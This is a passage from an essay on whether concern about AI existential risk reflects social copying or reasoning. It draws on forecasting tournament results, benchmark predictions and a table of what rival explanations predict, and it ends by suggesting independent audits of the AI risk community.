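The forecaster collaboration grew out of a larger tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It gathered 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe more broadly, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, hardly moved either side.

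By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of those were about how well AI would do on tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given the actual results.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
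| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, underestimated it more. A defender of AI risk belief can fairly cite this against the claim that worried people exaggerate what AI can do.

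It doesn't show that experts are better forecasters in general, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all the settled questions. The experts were further off on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. For example, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid change in their own fields, and AI did change rapidly.

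Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Most importantly for the debunker, forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk, so this record gives no reason to trust worried people's judgement either less or more than other people's.

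Even a clear winner would have left much unsettled. The experts in the tournament weren't a sample of the AI risk community, although some studied existential risk for a living. Someone can also predict test scores well and still be wrong about whether a highly capable system would be dangerous. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit such questions badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

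More data are coming. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched a panel of 339 experts who answer questions about AI roughly every month, and the tournament's next batch of questions comes due in 2030. The most useful questions for testing a debunking argument would be about dangerous behaviour, such as whether an AI system will escape from a test by a certain date, with each forecaster's ties to the AI risk community recorded beforehand.

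### What would each explanation predict?

The critic explains the belief by saying that people mainly copied it from each other. The two main rival explanations are that people mainly reached it by assessing arguments and evidence, and that the community mainly attracted people who were already sympathetic to it.

| Observation | Mainly copied | Mainly reached by assessing arguments | Mainly selected for prior sympathy |
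|---|---|---|---|
| When people become worried | After their friends do, whatever they have read | After reading or seeing evidence, with or without worried friends | Before they join |
| A lottery for fellowship places | Winners become more worried than losers, and reading alone has little effect | Winners become more worried, and reading alone has nearly the same effect | Winners and losers end up about equally worried |
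| A polished case for a tiny danger | Groups accept it if respected members do | Most people find the flaws | People accept it if it suits their outlook |
| A respected member stops worrying but gives no reason | Many follow | A few take it as a hint that she knows something | Few follow |
| A result that people had said would reassure them | Estimates fall only if others' do | Estimates fall roughly as promised | Estimates hardly change |
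| Someone moves away and loses touch | Worry fades | Worry stays until new evidence arrives | Worry stays |

More than one process will shape real people's beliefs. Someone may join a community because she likes speculative arguments, find one of them convincing, and then copy her exact estimate of the risk from a friend. A sensible study would estimate how much each process contributed, and might find that copying explains people's estimates much better than it explains why they worry at all.

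The last column can also support a debunking. If the community consists mostly of people who would have feared any powerful new technology, their agreement is weak evidence about AI. But then their temperament explains their worry, and they would be just as worried without the links between them. If the first column fits best, the critic still has to ask how the first few believers came to worry.

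### Is this standard too strict?

If all six kinds of evidence support the critic, she has undercut the community's testimony, and an outsider should give its agreement almost no weight. To show that the risk is negligible, she would still need evidence or arguments about AI, for instance that systems remain controllable as they become more capable, or that no system could kill everyone even if it tried.

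A debunker may object that hardly any criticism of a social group has met such a standard. Historians exposed the tobacco industry's campaign without a lottery or a calibrated simulation. Demanding both would protect every insular group from scrutiny, especially one that keeps its records private.

The objection is right that we shouldn't demand all this before anyone may criticise the community. But how much evidence a critic needs depends on what she concludes. To claim that the community "would have believed it anyway", she needs strong evidence, because she is making a strong claim about a history that didn't happen. She needs much less to recommend that the community get someone from outside to check its work. Companies hire auditors without first finding evidence of fraud, because an audit costs little compared with an undetected mistake.

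We already know enough about the AI risk community to justify that weaker conclusion. Its members often share friends, funders and reading, and the drug-gene data suggest that confirmation by an unconnected team is worth more than confirmation by the same team. Funders could pay researchers with no ties to the community to repeat its most influential experiments. Forecasters could record their estimates before seeing anyone else's, and fellowships with too many good applicants could hold lotteries and publish the results. AI companies that employ confident sceptics could do the same.
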